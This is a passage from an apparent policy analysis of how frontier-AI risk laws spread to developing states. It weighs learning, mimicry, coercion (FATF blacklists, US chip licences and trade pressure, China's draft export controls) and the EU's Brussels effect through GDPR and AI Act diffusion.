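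By that standard, the study of smoking rules has a weakness too. Shipan and Volden measured learning by how widely other cities had adopted a rule, but researchers more often use the number of earlier adopters as a sign of emulation. Shipan and Volden had a reasonable defence, since smoking restrictions had a good record in public health research and cities rarely repealed them, so wide adoption was a fair sign of success. They acknowledge that the measure would be harder to interpret for a policy without such a record, and frontier-risk rules do not have one yet.

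A government's motives can also change. Kittel and Raess (2008) note that a common statistical measure of influence summarises the relation between two countries over the whole study period. If a state copied a law for show and began to learn from it five years later, the measure would average the two phases together.

Gilardi (2010) calls learning a "particularly elusive hypothesis", though he thinks Volden and colleagues may have been too gloomy about the evidence for it.

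### How far evidence should move a government

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a government thinks a rule has a 30 percent chance of working, which is odds of 3 to 7. Two other countries try the rule and each has a success. A useless rule can also be followed by good results, through luck, but suppose that success is twice as likely if the rule works. Each success then doubles the odds:

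- After one success, the odds are 6 to 7, or about 46 percent.
- After two, they are 12 to 7, or about 63 percent.

The second step is valid only if the successes are independent. If the second country repeated the first one's evaluation, the government should stay at 46 percent. Without any results, it should stay at 30 percent no matter how many countries have passed the rule, unless their decisions are evidence of whether it works.

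Failures are evidence too. Suppose success follows a working rule 80 percent of the time and a useless one 40 percent of the time. Each success then doubles the odds that the rule works, while each failure cuts them to a third, because failure is three times as likely under a useless rule (60 percent against 20). If a third country tried the rule and failed, the odds would drop from 12:7 to 4:7, a probability of about 36 percent. One failure would almost cancel two successes, so a government that wants to learn should follow repeals as closely as adoptions.

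Rules against rare disasters are especially hard to learn about in this way. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year without a working rule and half that with one. A year without a catastrophe is then 99 percent likely if the rule is useless and 99.5 percent likely if it works, so such a year should raise the government's confidence in the rule only from 30 percent to about 30.1 percent. Learning from catastrophe rates would therefore take many decades. Intermediate results would come sooner, such as whether developers found and fixed a dangerous capability because the law required them to look, or whether a regulator received incident reports in time to warn anyone.

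### Learning about the hazard, the rule and the politics

States can have evidence of a hazard long before they have evidence about whether a rule against it works. For example, a test or an incident may show that a model can break into a company's network before any country has enforced a rule to prevent this. Evidence of the hazard can justify a new law even if nobody knows how well the law will work. Braun and Gilardi (2006) distinguish a policy's effectiveness from its payoffs, and both affect whether it is worth adopting.

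Suppose a working rule would bring the government a net benefit of 10 units, and a useless one a net loss of 5. If the government gives the rule a 30 percent chance of working, its expected value is 3 minus 3.5, or −0.5, and the government should not adopt it. Then, after an incident abroad, the government concludes that the hazard is much worse than it had thought and that a working rule would bring a net benefit of 20. The expected value becomes 6 minus 3.5, or 2.5. Adoption now makes sense, although the government still gives the rule only a 30 percent chance of working.

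However, an incident does not show which rule to choose. Latin America's pension systems were running short of money, and Weyland stresses that this created a need for reform but didn't require privatisation. Similarly, a government might learn from a cyberattack that frontier models are dangerous, then copy the EU's text because its lawyers were familiar with it. It would have learned about the hazard but chosen its rule by mimicry. For many governments, this mixture seems more plausible than learning or mimicry alone.

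Politicians also learn which policies benefit them politically. Maggetti and Gilardi distinguish success in reaching a policy's goals, in putting it into practice and in winning political support, and they cite evidence that more than one of these affects what policymakers copy. American states were more likely to copy health insurance programmes for needy children if those programmes had raised coverage while keeping costs low. Other research by Gilardi found that policymakers were, in some circumstances, more likely to copy a policy that had helped the politicians who enacted it win re-election.

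A minister who sees a colleague abroad win praise for an AI bill learns that such a bill can be popular, but learns nothing about safety. Much of the diffusion literature would count this as learning, but the narrower meaning used here requires evidence about a hazard or about what a rule achieves. In practice, this kind of learning would also be hard to distinguish from mimicry, because in both cases the government has what it wanted once the bill passes.

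### When copying makes sense

A small government may do better to copy a competent state than to investigate for itself. Checking whether a computing threshold identifies the dangerous models requires specialists and preferably access to the models. This costs a country of five million people about as much as one of 300 million. If a competent government has already done the work, its decision to adopt the rule is evidence that the rule is sound.

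The earlier figures show when this is reasonable. Suppose a competent state is twice as likely to adopt a rule that works as one that doesn't. Its decision to adopt the rule then raises the small government's confidence that the rule works from 30 to 46 percent, just as an observed success would. With the original payoffs of 10 and −5, the expected value of copying rises from −0.5 to about 1.9. An investigation that settled the question would spare the government a 54 percent chance of losing 5, which is worth about 2.7. If the investigation would cost more than that, the government should copy the rule without one.

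Meseguer reached a related conclusion about trade policy, using a model of rational learning to explain why developing countries, particularly in Latin America, opened their economies to trade. Countries seemed especially sensitive to the experience of their neighbours and of countries that had performed well. She found that this was compatible with rational learning, though other scholars had treated it as a sign of mental shortcuts. A regional cluster of similar laws is therefore weak evidence of mimicry.

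The defence of copying holds only if the first state examined the rule itself, but parliaments sometimes pass a rule because it was the only compromise available. If ten more states then copy the law without checking it, the eleven laws provide no more evidence than the first, and the next government should still be at 46 percent.

Conditions must also be similar enough for a copied rule to work. The European Commission's powers are backed by a very large market, which a small state that copies the rule on fines doesn't have. The rule might work well in Europe and fail in the small state, much as a pension scheme designed for Chile might fail in a country with hardly any capital market.

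A government that copies a rule for good reasons should at least follow what happens to the rule in the country it came from. Tracking another state's amendments and court cases takes less work than the investigation the government skipped by copying. If it never checks whether the rule still exists there, it probably copied for some other reason.

### Tests for a particular law

It makes sense to check first whether a lender, donor or trading partner made the rule a condition, because governments under pressure can look like willing learners. After that, five questions are useful, though none is decisive alone.

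**Did good results come first?** If a government passes a law soon after another country publishes a favourable evaluation of a similar rule, and cites that evaluation, learning is plausible. If it acts after the other country's vote but before any results exist, it cannot have learned about the rule's effect, though it may have learned about the hazard. Committee minutes and consultation papers may record what officials had read before they decided. A ministry's later explanations are less reliable, because almost any government will claim to have studied the evidence.

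**Is the model successful or merely prestigious?** Often it is both, and then the question doesn't help. It helps most when a small, little-known country has good results and a powerful one has none, because a state that is learning should be interested in the small country. Shipan and Volden relied on a similar contrast, since a city can learn from places of any size but has little reason to imitate a smaller one. It also matters whether the success has anything to do with the rule. The EU, for example, was already rich and well governed before it had an AI law.

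**Did the drafters adapt the text?** The pension reforms suggest that better-informed governments change more of the text they borrow. But changes are a sign of learning only if they respond to a difference at home. A state with no frontier developer might require foreign companies to appoint a local representative, or add a way to obtain another regulator's test results. A shorter list of duties may only reflect lobbying. Unchanged text isn't always a bad sign. If several countries use the same incident-reporting form, developers can report faster and regulators can compare reports.

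**Do failed parts disappear?** Researchers have mostly studied how policies are adopted, but Gilardi (2016) points out that they can study abandonment in the same way. Adam suggests looking for policies that change often while the political situation stays stable. A new governing party may repeal a law out of ideology, whereas a government that revises its own law is more likely to have learned something new. The timing also needs checking. When Vietnam removed its systemic-risk tier in late 2025, the EU could not yet enforce the original, so there was no enforcement record from which to learn that it had failed.

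**Does the state fund its AI regulator?** A regulator's budget is harder to fake than a law's preamble. Poor states often underfund even laws they care about, so the fair comparison is with the same state's other regulators. If the central bank and the telecoms authority have staff but the AI authority has none three years after the law passed, poverty alone is a weak explanation, because even a very poor state can move two engineers from one office to another.

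## Pressure from outside: blacklists, trade terms and chip licences

Coercion should be easier to detect than learning or mimicry, because a government that wants others to change their laws has to tell them what it wants and what will happen if they refuse. One of the best-studied cases is the campaign against money laundering, which almost every country now has a law against. There is no comparable campaign for frontier AI. The outside pressure that developing states face over AI mostly concerns military security or trade, and some of it discourages them from regulating AI companies at all.

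### How a listing becomes a cost

The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, at first to curb the laundering of drug money. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Julia Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, describes an organisation with 39 voluntary members, a secretariat of 65 people in Paris and no power to punish anyone. That is less than half the staff of the EU's AI Office. Yet governments on other continents rewrite their criminal law to satisfy it. The process works roughly like this:

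1. Members agree on a standard. The first version, from 1990, had forty recommendations for national laws and regulators. Members later extended it to the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction.
2. Countries outside FATF join one of nine regional bodies and commit themselves to the same standard. The network now covers over 200 economies, few of which had any say in the original text.
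3. Experts from other countries and international organisations review each country's laws and how well they work.
4. A country with serious gaps gets time to negotiate and improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF puts it on one of two public lists, which it updates three times a year. The grey list names countries that have promised reforms and are under monitoring, and the black list names those with the most serious deficiencies.
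5. Foreign banks treat the listed country as a greater risk, which makes its payments slower and more expensive.
6. Local banks and businesses press their government to do what FATF wants.

FATF does not tell banks to avoid grey-listed countries. It had called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea when Case-Ruchala and Nance traced the history of the lists in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (2020). But a bank in New York or London can face heavy fines at home for handling dirty money, so it has reason to check payments from a listed country more closely or to stop serving that country's banks. Losing that service can badly hurt a small country, whose banks depend on larger foreign ones, called correspondent banks, to send and receive foreign currency.

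Morse's book follows this chain of events in Thailand and the Philippines, where local bankers pushed for the laws FATF wanted. Zerden explains that a listed government can't lobby FATF to lift the penalty, because the banks impose it on their own initiative.

Getting off the list can take years. Bulgaria promised reforms in October 2023, but FATF (2026) did not decide until June 2026 that the country had substantially completed them. Inspectors still had to visit to confirm that the reforms had begun and would last.

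In its early years, FATF relied on peer review, and its members could not agree even on a "white list" of countries with good systems. They began naming uncooperative jurisdictions in 2000 and listed more than twenty within two years, then suspended the process after strong criticism from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The present arrangement dates from 2010.

### Whether listing hurts as much as governments fear

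Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested whether banks do the enforcing. Using quarterly data for 2010 to 2015, she compared countries' cross-border bank liabilities, mainly deposits and debt securities, when they were on a list and when they were not. Liabilities were about 14 percent lower during a listing. She also found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

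Case-Ruchala and Nance re-ran the banking analysis and traced the result to missing data. Morse's model controlled for economic conditions and left out every observation that lacked one of those figures, so only 10 of the 47 listed countries remained. When they removed the controls, they could include all 47, and the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. They also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment. A comparison without controls can hide a real effect, but the controls had made little difference in the smaller sample.

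More recent evidence suggests that the cost is real. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates what a country's financial flows would have been without the grey-listing, using machine learning to choose among a large set of economic controls. It also looks for a sudden break on the date FATF published its decision, since a country's underlying weaknesses do not change overnight.

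Across both methods, banking and capital inflows fell by roughly 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Outflows changed less. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and only 40 to 70 percent of the lost flows came back after a country left the list. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite a study by Collin and colleagues of payment messages between banks, which found that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments.

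The size of the effect evidently depends on the sample and the method, but this matters less for explaining why states adopt the rules, because a finance minister has to decide before anyone knows what a listing will cost. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of blacklisting was like a gun to the head. A warning from the country's own banks may be enough to persuade a minister to adopt the rules.

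### Many laws, fewer results

Sharman argued in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008) that developing states adopted anti-money-laundering rules without evidence that the rules worked. His qualitative study attributed their decisions to coercion, competition and mimicry, and found little learning. On this account, a small state might pass much the same laws as a major financial centre, even if it had little money laundering, because a bad reputation could send investors to its rivals.

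Other scholars attribute less of FATF's influence to coercion. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite work that credits peer pressure, the growing profession of compliance staff, and FATF's success in persuading officials that money laundering was an important problem. Nance concluded in earlier research that FATF had less impact when it emphasised enforcement over creating and spreading knowledge. Some officials may therefore have learned about the dangers of money laundering while still knowing little about whether the rules would reduce it.

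By 2022, 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put FATF's recommendations into their laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022). Practice lagged well behind the law, and many countries still had difficulty prosecuting major cross-border cases and stopping criminals from using anonymous shell companies. FATF (2022) reported that 52 percent of countries had the laws needed to identify who really owns a company, but only 9 percent were meeting its effectiveness requirements in that area.

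Newer rules show a similar gap. FATF's "travel rule" requires companies that transfer cryptocurrency to pass on information about the sender and the recipient. FATF (2026) reported in July that 83 percent of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed the necessary legislation, up from 73 percent a year earlier. Many had yet to make the rules work in practice, and organised crime groups were using gaps in implementation to move billions.

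In the extreme version of this, which scholars call mock compliance, a state formally adopts a standard and then behaves as if it had not. This happens in wealthy countries too. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96 percent of states are at least largely compliant with FATF's directive to make money laundering a crime. But when researchers approached banks to test their customer screening, the banks often failed to screen properly, and those in wealthy countries were among the worst. The listed states are nevertheless mostly poorer ones. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* places all but three of them in the Global South.

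It is even harder to show that the standard reduces crime. *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) found that FATF had never shown that compliance made its goals more likely to be met. Reviewers had looked almost entirely at whether countries complied formally and appeared to run the required programmes. Morse's book leaves the question open, as do Lagarda and Verastegui, who measure lost finance and make no claim about money laundering.

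Poor countries therefore lose measurable amounts of finance for an uncertain benefit. Besides losing private finance, grey-listed countries tend to receive less development aid and less lending from multilateral banks, according to research by De Koker and colleagues cited by Lagarda and Verastegui. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance. A government that needs to restore its banks' foreign connections quickly has good reason to start with what reviewers can check most easily, usually the text of a law.

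FATF's defenders can reply that a law is worth having even if a government passed it under duress, because prosecutors can't charge anyone with financing terrorism until it is a crime. Reviewers have also become more demanding. In February, FATF (2026) said that its new round of reviews puts more emphasis on results, and relevant countries now receive a list of the main improvements they must make, with deadlines. The record so far supports a modest version of this defence. Over more than thirty years, pressure has changed laws in most of the world and has changed some practice.

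### Chip licences in the Gulf and elsewhere

In AI, the closest equivalent to access to the banking system is probably access to advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the best ones, so the US government can use export licences to influence who gets them.

The United States introduced export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, mainly to slow China's military modernisation. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have extended the controls to much of the world. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes the framework's three groups of countries: trusted allies would have had easy access to chips, countries of concern almost none, and the rest quotas.

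Most developing states would have been in the quota group. The White House offered to double the quota of any government that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with those of the United States, but it did not ask for a law requiring developers to test their models. Gupta and Reddie object that the framework sorted countries by their alliances and place in supply chains, without evidence that those countries were likely to turn AI into a weapon.

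The framework's one clear connection with frontier safety was that it restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, using the threshold of 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The EU's systemic-risk tier also requires developers to protect their models from theft, but protecting a model doesn't show whether it can help someone make a weapon.

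Within four months the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. A government that had changed its laws in early 2025 to earn a bigger quota would have lost that quota by the summer. In December 2025 the administration went further and authorised sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that such reversals were easy because officials had never defined precisely what harm the controls should prevent, so the debate could shift to commercial advantage.

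Washington then dealt with the Gulf states through individual approvals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on the condition that they met security and reporting requirements. American officials had long worried that China could obtain chips in the Gulf or gain the use of them.

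These conditions apply to two companies and don't require either government to pass a frontier-risk law. The Emirates still had none in July 2026, though few states have had more reason to please Washington over chips. This suggests that licences in their present form do not spread frontier-risk rules.

The United States could use chip licences to require data centre operators to report any training run above a computing threshold, or to refuse customers who had not tested their models. These conditions would probably have the most influence on states that want to host very large data centres. A government whose citizens mostly use foreign models over the internet needs few advanced chips and has less to lose. The leverage may also weaken with time. Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese companies have already trained leading models on chips that complied with the export controls.

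### Trade terms that discourage regulation

American trade policy gives developing states a reason to avoid rules that affect American technology companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose higher tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. He objected to taxes on digital services and rules for online platforms and markets, and did not mention frontier risk. But a frontier-risk rule would also apply largely to American companies, and trade officials in Kenya or Brazil could not be sure that the US government would treat it differently.

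American officials have been more explicit about AI in speeches. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning at the Paris AI summit that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry". Vance attached no penalty to the warning, but his government was threatening tariffs on several other grounds, so it could still make a minister cautious about regulating AI.

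Trade agreements are more specific, and their effect on AI rules is less obvious. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, as it took effect in 2020, bars each country from demanding the source code of the others' companies, or algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of selling software. Regulators can still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection.

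Mexico could therefore probably demand code from an American developer after a serious incident. Its legal case would be weaker if it required every developer to hand over code before release. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code, but a rule requiring only test results would largely avoid the problem. The article protects trade secrets and does not mention AI safety, yet anyone drafting a frontier-risk law in Mexico would have to work around it.

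Malaysia made broader promises in the trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025. It agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and to consult Washington before making a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. Neither promise rules out a frontier-risk law, but the second could make Malaysia hesitate to sign a digital agreement with the EU that included frontier-risk rules.

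Vietnam was also negotiating trade terms with the United States in autumn 2025, while drafters were removing the systemic-risk tier from its AI bill. The talks gave officials one more reason to avoid placing new obligations on American companies, though the drafts do not show whether the US government raised the subject.

The EU's market pulls in the opposite direction, because companies that want to sell there have to follow its rules. For a developing state, a tariff can begin within weeks, whereas any benefit from matching EU law would probably take years to appear.

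### China's draft export controls

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The controls would not cover the use of a model by people abroad through a website, app or programming interface, or technology already public through open-source releases.

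If an African government wanted a Chinese company to install its newest restricted model on local servers, perhaps to keep citizens' data in the country, the company might have to apply for a licence. The controls would not apply if the government's employees used the model over the internet or downloaded an older version that was already public. The draft could therefore push states towards services that run in China, where the developer and the Chinese government keep more control over the model.

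The ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim, so the draft has more to do with safety than the American trade agreements do. A licensing officer could in principle stop a company from deploying a model that gives dangerous help with biology. But the duty would fall on the Chinese exporter, and the draft does not offer easier access to countries that adopt their own safety laws. A refusal could give an importing state some protection, though the state would have no say in the decision. Officials could also block a useful model for commercial or diplomatic reasons and describe those reasons as security.

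### What a FATF for frontier AI would need

The table compares these kinds of pressure with FATF's.

| | FATF | US chip licences | US trade pressure | China's draft controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Forty recommendations for national law and practice | Security and reporting conditions for the buyer | Limits on taxes and rules that affect US companies | Controls on 23 technologies |
| Review | Experts from other countries and international bodies assess each country | US officials assess the buyer | US officials judge foreign laws | Chinese officials would assess the export |
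| List | Public grey and black lists of countries | None based on safety laws | None based on safety laws | A list of technologies |
| Penalty | Slower and costlier payments, fewer banking links | No chips | Tariffs, possibly no chips | No deployment abroad |
| Likely effect on frontier-risk laws | Does not apply | Little so far | Discourages them | Little |

Only one of FATF's four components, the penalty, already exists for AI. The United States can withhold chips or raise tariffs, and China could withhold models. Neither uses these powers to reward states for adopting frontier-risk rules. There is no agreed standard for what the laws of a state without frontier developers should include, no regular peer review of national AI regulators, and no list of states that fall short.

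A standard would be hard to agree on while the EU enforces legal duties and the White House prefers voluntary commitments. One power acting alone might not get far. According to Zerden's review of Morse's book, the European Commission tried and failed in 2019 to run its own list of countries with weak money-laundering controls. Zerden takes this as evidence of how much FATF's expertise and legitimacy matter. An EU list of countries with weak AI laws would probably meet at least as much resistance, particularly if it included the United States.

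Writing the missing standard may be easier than finding companies that would act on an AI blacklist as banks act on FATF's lists. Banks respond to those lists partly because their own regulators can punish them for handling criminal money. An AI company faces no such punishment at home for serving customers in a country without a frontier-risk law. It would have little reason to charge those customers more or turn them away, so a listing would embarrass the country but have little other effect.

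Powerful states also have less reason to press for these laws. Criminals can move money to whichever country has the weakest controls, so one lax financial centre undermines the rules everywhere else. A state with no frontier developer creates no comparable gap unless someone trains or runs dangerous models on its territory. That may be why the United States has attached security conditions to data centres in the Gulf but has shown little interest in whether Kenya or Peru regulates frontier developers.

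Coercion is therefore a poor explanation for the bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. None of the pressure described here rewards their governments for making frontier developers assess risks, and American trade policy gives them some reason not to require it. In July 2025, for example, the United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered its treatment of American digital companies. Brazil's AI bill was already before the Chamber of Deputies and remained there a year later.

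## Market access and the spread of data protection law

The EU has spread some of its rules abroad through access to its market, without a blacklist or a tariff. A company that wants to sell in the EU must follow EU rules there, and following them everywhere may be cheaper than running two versions of its business. Other governments may then copy the rules, perhaps to make trade with Europe easier. Data protection law is the best-known example, and some scholars and EU officials expected the AI Act to spread the same way.

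### How a European rule becomes a global one

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists the five conditions in her theory:

1. The EU market is big enough that companies want to sell there.
2. The EU has the capacity to write rules and enforce them.
3. Its rules are strict enough that a company following them will usually satisfy other countries too.
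4. The target is inelastic, meaning that regulation does not greatly change demand for the product.
5. The product is non-divisible, meaning that a company cannot make one version for the EU and another for everyone else, or can do so only at too high a cost.

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) instead explains the fourth condition as producers' limited ability to take their business away from the EU. On either reading, the effect fails if people can easily avoid the regulated market.

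Under these conditions, companies voluntarily apply the EU's rules worldwide, which is the de facto Brussels effect. The de jure effect is other states writing those rules into their own law. In Bradford's theory, the first can lead to the second because companies that already follow EU rules everywhere lobby other states to impose them on their competitors.

The de facto effect is not policy diffusion, because no second government has decided anything. A European law might give people in Kenya better privacy settings while Kenyan law stays the same. Laws can also spread without the market mechanism that Bradford describes. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, regards foreign legislatures' copying of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as one of the most significant Brussels effects, but he does not attribute it to that mechanism.

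After the GDPR took effect in 2018, Apple, Google and other large companies adopted its standards for their global markets, according to Crum, and it inspired laws in California and Brazil. Companies had to rebuild the systems that collect, store and process personal data, and after that they had little reason to keep weaker ones running elsewhere.

### What a state could gain by copying the GDPR

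The GDPR restricts the transfer of personal data out of the EU. The European Commission can lift most of the restrictions for a country by issuing an adequacy decision, which certifies that the country's data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Companies in other countries need another legal route, such as contract clauses that the Commission has approved in advance or binding rules for a whole corporate group. A data protection authority must approve the group rules, which can take years. A call centre in Nairobi can therefore handle a German retailer's customer records, but this takes more legal work than it would for a competitor in Buenos Aires, because Argentina has an adequacy decision.

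Much of the available detail on developing states comes from *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a report by the Center for Data Innovation at ITIF, a think tank. The report urges these states to reject wholesale adoption of EU-style rules, so its choice of evidence may favour that position. But it also cites a study which found that countries with an EU adequacy decision had up to 14 percent more digital trade. The gain included trade with other countries that had adequacy decisions, a "club effect" that leaves outsiders further behind. Most members are rich, and a state that exports few digital services would probably gain less.

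The EU has rewarded few developing states with an adequacy decision. ITIF counted 16 such decisions in force at the start of 2026, and classed only two of the beneficiaries, Argentina and Uruguay, as part of the Global South. No country in sub-Saharan Africa had one. Kenya, India and South Africa had adopted laws resembling the GDPR without receiving a decision. The EU had supported Kenya's bill and later praised the law as a model.

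The European Commission alone decides whether a country's data protection is adequate, and it can ask for more than a similar statute. Japan already had a data protection law, but it had to adopt supplementary rules for data from the EU. The adequacy decision for the United Kingdom has an expiry date, which lets the Commission reconsider if British law moves away from the EU's.

According to ITIF, the EU also encouraged countries that wanted access to its market to adopt Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, as a step towards a GDPR-style law.

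### Trade, pressure or imitation

ITIF describes this as coercion and "regulatory imperialism". That is partly right, because the Commission controls a valuable benefit and sets the terms for it. But adequacy also creates competition, since a government may want it mainly because rival exporters have it. Coercion and competition are difficult to separate in practice, because a finance ministry worried about losing contracts to Argentina would support the same bill as one that felt pressured by the Commission.

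Neither explanation accounts well for the states that copied the GDPR and received nothing. Their governments may have overestimated their chances, or they may have had other reasons, such as protecting their citizens or having a law that looked modern. Kenya borrowed heavily from the GDPR even though the African Union already had its own convention on cyber security and personal data. If Kenya had only wanted a respectable privacy law, the African text might have been enough. Its preference for the GDPR could have come from the EU's market, reputation or help with drafting, or from a belief that the GDPR was better.

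ITIF cites research that found strong signs of "Europeanisation" in privacy standards outside Europe, and it attributes the trend to governments seeking market access and political favour. Similar standards alone do not establish that motive. Trade figures add little evidence because the EU trades with nearly every country, so almost any country that copied its law would also be a trading partner.

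### Laws without working regulators

Egypt passed its data protection law in 2020 but still had no data protection authority in 2022. ITIF attributes the delay largely to inadequate funding and a lack of expertise. Kenya set up a regulator, which reported a resource gap of 76 percent under the government's plan for 2022 to 2025, leaving it with about a quarter of what it said it needed. Agencies have reason to overstate their needs, but even if the regulator needed only half as much as it said, it had only about half of that amount.

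India passed its data protection law in 2023. Its central board would have to oversee roughly 600 million entities without any state-level offices, and critics expect it to pursue only the largest technology companies. Such narrow enforcement would be a serious weakness for people with a complaint against a local lender or clinic, but it would matter much less for a rule about frontier models, because there are so few developers to oversee.

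In 2022 Cape Verde's regulator issued more than 1,300 authorisations for international data transfers, about five every working day, and imposed no fines for breaches of data protection law. ITIF reports a similar pattern in other African countries. The Cape Verdean office was clearly busy with the part of its job that businesses needed in order to operate, so this was not quite mock compliance.

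If governments had adopted data protection laws mainly to keep data moving, their regulators would probably approve transfers and issue no fines. But a regulator with very little money might do the same even if its government cared deeply about privacy, because approving a transfer takes less work than investigating a company. The absence of fines in one year also doesn't prove that companies ignored the law, since some may have changed their practices without being punished.

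### What the copied laws cost

Some of ITIF's evidence does not support its central claim that GDPR-style laws have held developing economies back. ITIF cites a study that attributes a 9.1 percent fall in South Africa's gross output between 2013 and 2018 to growing restrictions on data flows, but the GDPR took effect only at the end of that period. ITIF also describes Kenya's technology sector as flourishing before the country's 2019 law but gives no comparable figures for investment afterwards.

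ITIF also argues that the GDPR encourages data localisation, the requirement to keep data inside a country, and that this diverts scarce electricity and data centre capacity in Africa. But the same report says that data transfers from African countries continue much as before, with more bureaucracy. If so, the burden of these laws is probably closer to extra paperwork than to building new data centres.

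The figures from Europe are more convincing. One study found that the GDPR led EU companies to store 26 percent less data and process 15 percent less, compared with American companies. Another found that profits fell by 8.1 percent on average, with small businesses bearing most of the burden. These are effects of the original law in rich countries with active regulators, and a copy that nobody enforces might have much smaller effects. Some of the reduction in stored data may also have been the law's purpose. ITIF counts it as a loss, but people whose health records were deleted might consider it a benefit.

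Brazil's law seems to have changed what companies do. By 2021 the country had a $3 billion market for technologies that protect privacy, and 17 Western suppliers and four Brazilian ones had entered it. ITIF presents this as foreign companies capturing the benefits. The size of the market also suggests that Brazilian businesses were spending money to comply, which they had little reason to do if they expected the law to remain unenforced.

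The report does not estimate the value of better privacy, so it cannot show whether the benefits outweighed the costs. Its arguments also apply to some AI rules more than others. Copying the EU's rules for high-risk AI could burden many small local companies, much as data protection law does. But a provision on frontier risk would apply to only a few foreign developers, and would hurt a start-up in Nairobi mainly if one of them stopped offering its model in Kenya.

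### No adequacy decision for AI law

Copying the AI Act does not earn a government anything like an adequacy decision. The Act applies to companies anywhere that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, and to foreign providers whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. A Kenyan company that sold hiring software to a German employer would have the same European duties whether or not Kenya had copied the Act, though a similar law at home might give it some practice in complying.

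The trade motive is even weaker for frontier-risk provisions, because the adopting states have no frontier developers whose exports a copied law could help.

Corporate lobbying is also less likely to spread these rules. An American developer that follows EU rules everywhere might want its American rivals to do the same, but it would gain little by asking Kenya or Peru to legislate, because it has no rivals there. It may prefer that they have no rules. Almada warns that the companies that could spread the EU's approach may instead oppose it if they find the rules too cumbersome or can avoid them by selling a different product elsewhere.

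Almada expects the AI Act to be influential, but less so than the GDPR. Many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to implement its rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and some governments want to develop their own approach. The results so far support this forecast. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that few countries had imitated the Act. Peru stood out with two AI laws and seventeen bills, but analysts doubted that it had the capacity to oversee them.

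The EU could promote the Council of Europe's AI treaty as it did Convention 108, but a state could ratify that treaty and write a matching law without placing any duty on frontier developers.

### Early forecasts

If few governments copy the AI Act, the de facto effect becomes more important, because it could make models safer in countries with no AI law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought this effect was particularly likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. They also expected the EU to have a lasting influence by being the first to define in practice what developing trustworthy AI means. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, however, predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

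Neither forecast has had a fair test. Siegmann and Anderljung wrote mostly about high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for them. The EU added the Act's chapter on general-purpose models late, after critics complained that the draft did not cover models like GPT.

Crum, writing in 2025, gives three reasons to expect AI to differ from earlier digital technologies: its risks are much less certain, companies may welcome regulation that makes customers trust their products, and the market may not be dominated by a few giants. He therefore expects governments to try different approaches and borrow selectively from each other, which political scientists call experimentalist governance. His third reason is weak for frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to train. That concentration should help the EU, because changing the behaviour of five or six developers could change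 the models that most of the world uses.

### Can a company keep its safeguards in Europe?

The main dispute is over the fifth condition, non-divisibility. In April 2026 Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argued that companies can divide AI compliance by market in a way they could not with data protection. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the trained model can stay the same everywhere while the documents around it change. A company could give European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and give everyone else the legal minimum. Producing two sets of documents is cheap compared with building the model, which the company has already paid for.

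M. V. Iradukunda had taken the opposite view in an October 2025 article for the ILINA Program on AI safety in the Global South. According to Schwab and colleagues, she argued that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice consistently apply to the model rather than to the systems built on it. Because customising a model for each market would be expensive, she argued, companies that sign the Code would follow it worldwide.

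The two disagree less than it first appears, since both accept that European safeguards for frontier models, which matter most here, could reach other countries. Christoph makes an exception for these models because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. He adds that the EU could influence such changes only if it specified its requirements early enough.

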